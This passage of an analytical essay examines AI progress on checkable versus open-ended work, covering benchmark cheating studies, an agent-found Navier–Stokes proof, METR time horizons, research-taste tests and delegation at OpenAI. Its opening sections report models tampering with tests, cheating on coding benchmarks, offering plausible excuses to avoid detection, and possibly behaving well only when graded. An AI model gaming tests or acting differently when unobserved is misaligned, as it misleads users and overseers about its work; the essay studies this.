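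Better tests also help, though they can have drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored ordinary performance and stopped tampering, but not the other kinds of cheating. This trade-off affects long reasoning more than best-of-n, because a model that repairs its own code needs to see some test results, whereas a user can choose among finished programs with tests the model never saw. Hidden tests would still accept wrong answers that passed by chance.

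OpenAI expects flaws in benchmarks to become easier to find as models improve. Models can also look for cheating directly, but they catch less of it on larger tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems and 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as Opus 4.1's argument about compatibility. The same behaviour would be even harder to detect in advice to Bob, because slanted advice may not break a rule or leave behind an altered test.

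The evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. The seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal, but greater capability alone doesn't eliminate it.

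Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be careful with low cheating rates. A model that behaves well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour would get the same score on a test for cheating as a model that behaves well because the user asked it to. The two might act very differently when nobody is checking.

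## What AI use in mathematics, research and paid work shows in 2026

A controlled experiment can hold the model or the candidate answers fixed and change one thing at a time. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because, from one generation of models to the next, developers change the training, spend more computing on each answer and target new tasks. If checkable work improves faster, any of these changes could be the reason. But the largest searches and the longest projects happen outside controlled experiments, and only ordinary use shows which goals people give AI.

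### A proof from 10,000 agents

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and credited the solution to one of its internal models. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, and that a computer checked the proof.

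That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Because a proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, OpenAI could rely on the final result without trusting any particular agent. If the agents also ran the checker on intermediate results, they could build on one another's work without carrying over mistakes. The agents in Vaid's experiments had no such protection and copied one another's cheats.

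The contribution of the search itself is harder to measure. OpenAI used an unreleased model on a problem it chose, so the training, computing power and task all differed from earlier attempts. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If people supplied the central idea, the agents had much less left to find. A clearer test would run one model on the same problem with 10, 100 and 10,000 agents, with and without the proof checker.

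Even in mathematics, a precise question can leave out part of what people want to know. The official statement of the prize problem accepts a blow-up caused by an outside force, so OpenAI had answered the question as written without settling whether a fluid can blow up without one. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

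Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader complaint. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) declared that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

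This is a real example of Christiano's worry. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding, because people could rarely do it without developing ideas that others could learn and use. A huge search can make it a weaker sign. The checker tests only whether each step follows from earlier ones, so it gives the same verdict to an illuminating proof and one that nobody can follow. If someone asked the same 10,000 agents, in plain words, for the explanation that would teach mathematicians the most, the agents could write 10,000 explanations, but no program could pick out the best one.

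The case differs from Christiano's police force because the proof is correct and nobody has faked anything. The complaint is about uneven competence and where companies direct their effort. It is a judgment by people who know the field well, but they didn't measure whether understanding has slowed. People can study a correct proof after it appears, so understanding might only be delayed by a few years. Harm is more likely if solving crowds out explaining, for example if students avoid problems a machine might solve first. One useful sign will be how often mathematicians borrow methods from AI-written proofs in their own work.

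### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

Outside mathematics, the best-known measure of progress comes from METR, the organization that found project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes tests. METR gives each model a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, which is usually longer than the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has the form

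P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

The tasks in earlier versions of this measure come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. On these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025.

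In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measure with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

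The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the earlier calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. In the new suite, most of the human times are estimates.

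Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR also added tasks that require judgment and that a program can't grade. In one, models designed AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". In Faisal's version of the negative finding, none was good enough for METR to use. The most likely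 explanation for both findings is that the bar marks an acceptable design and that METR would want something better before using it.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a problem for search, because a model that scores arguments poorly can't reliably choose the best of its own.

Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" on tasks where nobody can say for sure what a good result looks like. The published findings show that AI is less capable on such tasks, but not that it is improving more slowly. A year earlier, every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", so AI has improved at this kind of work too. There are few judgment tasks, and nobody has found a way to convert ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" into doublings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

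The causes are uncertain too. Developers have trained models heavily on code with reinforcement learning, newer models can use more computing on each task, and METR chose different kinds of tasks for the two comparisons. Models may show weak judgment because they lack practice, because nothing checks their work as they go, or because a good evaluation is hard to design.

### Does checking matter within METR's tasks?

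An independent analysis, done with METR's support, tested whether ease of checking predicts which of the earlier tasks models find easy. A program could mark all of these tasks at the end, but only some of them let a model check its score cheaply while it was still working. The analysis had three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 features. These included whether a model could check its score as often as it liked, whether it could improve in small steps, and whether it needed any new ideas.
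2. For each task, the analyst took the average success rate of four recent models and subtracted the rate that METR's curve predicts from human time alone. A positive difference means that the task is easier for AI than its length suggests.
3. The analyst compared these differences for tasks with and without each feature.

Ease of checking had no clear effect. The three combinations of features that the analyst had picked in advance as most promising all had small effects, one of them opposite to what was expected. The only feature that was statistically significant, and only barely, was whether a model could do the task by combining known approaches.

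This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which any task becomes much easier for AI once its results are easy to check. It is only weak evidence against the broader version, because the analysis covered tasks that a program can mark and included none like advising Bob. The intervals were also wide, GPT-5.4 may have graded some features badly, and the analyst still believes that AI is unusually strong on some kinds of task. The analyst's best guess was that familiarity and the ability to improve in small steps both matter, and that they are hard to separate because developers train on many tasks that have both.

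Models do better on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, than expected from METR's time-horizon estimates. METR has speculated that this is because MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies also record how agents perform on work delegated by their own researchers. The researchers need the results, so nobody selected these tasks for being easy to mark. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put success without human help at 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varies a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex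 coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

The low coding figure doesn't fit well with the simple claim that AI does better when results are easy to check. Engineers can usually test whether a complex software system runs, how fast it is and whether its output is correct. AI may have failed on these systems for other reasons, such as their size or the background knowledge they require. Ease of checking is only one influence on success, and difficulty may have mattered more here.

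The success rate doubled in eight months, which is fast progress on real work, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from search. During that time, OpenAI's models changed, researchers spent much more on running them, and the mix of tasks changed as researchers learned what to delegate. The success rate could rise without better models if researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents usually fail, or it could rise less than the models improved if researchers started delegating harder tasks.

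The success rate on ordinary tasks is much lower than METR's horizon would suggest. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours on METR's tasks, yet agents at OpenAI succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks agents can do inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for the real tasks as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the estimates from the chart would be about nine hours and six hours.

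Naam blames the selection of benchmark tasks, which Wei also noted. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark and leave out the messier parts of a job. If researchers mostly track ability on checkable tasks, this measurability bias in their evidence will lead them to overestimate how well AI does other tasks.

But several other differences could help explain the gap. METR's human testers know little about a project when they start, so they probably take longer than someone who already works on it. A "40-hour" task in METR's suite might take an insider two or three days. Naam discusses the objection that researchers at OpenAI may give agents vague or even impossible requests. A model may also lack background that everyone in the office has. Naam also had to estimate METR horizons for some models from their scores on a general ability index. The gap is large enough that these problems probably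 don't explain all of it, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole factor of 33 to checking.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), has a similar gap. The company used a model to classify whether each delegated task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The reported success rates therefore cover only tasks whose outcome the model could determine. If agents do worse on the excluded tasks, the true success rate is lower, and the people who run the agents may not know it either.

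### Two tests of research taste

Researchers often say that AI still lacks "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. A paper's importance may take years to emerge, so taste should be hard to improve through search. Two tests of research taste in 2026 gave very different results.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing, so it gained 10 of the 27 points between guessing and human performance. Its true gain may be smaller, because with 92 pairs about one guesser in 20 would score below 40% or above 60% by luck, and a lucky high score becomes more likely as researchers test more models. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below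 chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it.

These models were better than their predecessors at many other tasks, so their failure to improve here suggests that gains elsewhere don't automatically carry over to judging proposals. That failure is weak evidence of a decline, for the same statistical reason. The experts' estimated 77% also shows that people often disagree about which proposal is better, so a model with excellent but unusual taste would score badly.

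*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), tested taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill couldn't determine the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, similar to the pace of METR's horizons.

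This is strong evidence that at least some kinds of judgment are improving. Choosing a good experiment requires judgment, and nobody gave the models a list of right choices. But the models in *TasteVal* received results after each experiment and could change their plans, whereas in *TASTE* they had to choose between proposals without trying either one. Jaffe and Sherburn also needed a way to tell when two attempts had made equal progress, so that they could compare efficiency. Their tasks left the method open but had results that could be compared.

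Fast feedback could explain the results of both tests. Models do well when they can try an idea and learn from the outcome, and poorly when the outcome would take years to arrive. But the tests also differ in subject, models and amount of computing used, so we can't be sure. A useful follow-up would be to show a model each *TASTE* proposal with the results of a small pilot experiment, and check whether its agreement with the experts rises.

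To measure how much models help human researchers, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

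Random assignment and a fixed task remove two of the usual problems, though the two models still differ in training and perhaps in how much computing they use. The program's running time is an ideal automatic score. If METR repeated the experiment with a task that people have to judge, such as designing an evaluation, comparing the speed-ups on the two tasks would give direct evidence of whether newer models help more when results can be checked automatically.

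### Paid work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting at which the model reasons more. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

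These scores rose very sharply in 13 months, on work that a program doesn't mark. If AI could improve only at tasks that are easy to check automatically, they should have stayed low.

The rise may still look more sudden than the underlying improvement, for the same reason as with the ten-step mathematics problem. If a project has ten parts and fails when any one is bad, getting each part right 91.5% of the time instead of 69% raises the success rate from 2.5% to 41%. Training and computing both changed over the year, and the index doesn't separate their effects. The 41.3% figure depends on the high-effort setting, so running Fable 5.2 at low effort on the same projects would easily show how much the extra reasoning contributes.

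It also matters that people could agree on the results. A brief describes what the client wants, and someone comparing a new version with a professional's can often tell within minutes whether it is as good. An agent can also check parts of a project as it works, such as whether a file opens or a page displays properly. These projects are probably near the middle of the range from Sudoku to advising Bob, close to the large website that a layperson can try out. The index shows that AI can improve quickly without an automatic test, but it provides much less evidence about goals for which people have no finished example to compare.

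Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take the opposite view of the trend in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had helped to prove the limits of resampling with imperfect verifiers in 2024. The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability.

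Results on evaluation design, philosophical arguments and safety proposals are good evidence of a wide gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose a model can do 40-hour checkable tasks and four-hour open-ended tasks, and both lengths grow tenfold in a year, to 400 and 40 hours. The difference has grown from 36 hours to 360, but the ratio is still ten to one. METR has found this sort of pattern across subjects, with similar exponential trends but very different horizons. If AI were advancing faster on checkable goals, the ratio would grow too.

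*TASTE* suggests that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work might be growing, since its scores didn't improve while other abilities did. The Remote Labor Index and *TasteVal* suggest that AI can improve quickly on a good deal of work that people would once have called open-ended. The gap could be growing for the work that is hardest to check while narrowing for work that is only moderately hard to check.

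### What people delegate

The allocation claim is that people might hand over mostly the goals they can check, even if AI were equally good at everything. OpenAI's records are useful for examining this because its researchers have excellent models and strong reasons to use them. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI estimates that its research organization used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

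The company sorted this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and data sets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share of what agents wrote. By August every category had grown, with large increases in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

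The measure exaggerates this apparent allocation. OpenAI counted the tokens agents produced, and a decision about what to study may fit in a paragraph while a night of monitoring fills many pages. Researchers might ask for advice on every important decision and still devote only a tiny share of tokens to planning.

They may also keep doing the planning themselves for reasons unrelated to measurement. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and a company could insist on that even if an agent gave better advice. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers may have stepped in because the agents were failing, or because they hadn't fully described what they wanted at the start.

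A better test would be to ask people why they kept each task. If researchers say the agent's plans are bad, uneven competence is the cause. If they say they can't tell whether its plans are good, people are allocating tasks by how easily they can check the work. OpenAI could collect such answers, since it surveyed its researchers about their AI use for the November report.

Delegation can make progress uneven even when the agents do everything they are given very well. Suppose that agents do the delegated part of a project ten times as fast as people, and that the rest takes as long as before. If s is the share of the original working time that people delegate, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

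1 / ((1 − s) + s/10).

With 60% delegated, the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. With 30%, it goes about 1.4 times as fast. Agents that worked a hundred times as fast as people would raise the first figure only to about 2.5 and leave the second at about 1.4. This fits OpenAI's expectation that the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. It also means AI can speed up a field a lot while people make the main decisions. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Under this formula, doubling the pace requires delegating about 56% of the work.

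### Whether safety research falls behind

The same formula can help compare the pace of safety research with that of capabilities research, which matters more than the overall pace because safety research is one of the things that should keep more capable AI in check. If people can delegate 60% of the work of making models more capable but only 30% of the work of making them safe, AI will widen the gap between the two, even if every agent does exactly what people ask. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

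Progress in some safety research is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. Each failure had a measure, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Agents may therefore speed up this part of safety research as much as they speed up ordinary engineering.

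Other parts look much slower. Models did little better than guessing on the *TASTE* proposals, which were about AI safety. METR's tests found models barely passable at designing evaluations, which researchers rely on heavily to learn whether a model is dangerous. Agents that work to reduce a deception score can't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned what the test measures, unless somebody supplies a better test.

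Making models more capable also requires judgment, for example about which research directions will succeed, but a poor choice there often shows up fairly soon, when a new model scores no better on the tasks it was meant to improve on. A poor choice in safety research may show up only in a rare, high-stakes situation, after people have come to rely on the model. A larger share of safety research than of capabilities research therefore probably has slow feedback, though no study has compared the two fields directly.

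OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but warns that it can't assume progress in safety will keep pace with capabilities. In August, it restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra model, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. The restriction had nothing to do with ease of measurement, but the shift suggests that computing is soon put to other uses rather than held back until slower work catches up.

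Better evaluations would make parts of safety research easier to check and therefore easier to delegate to AI, but METR's staff still have to design the evaluations they use.
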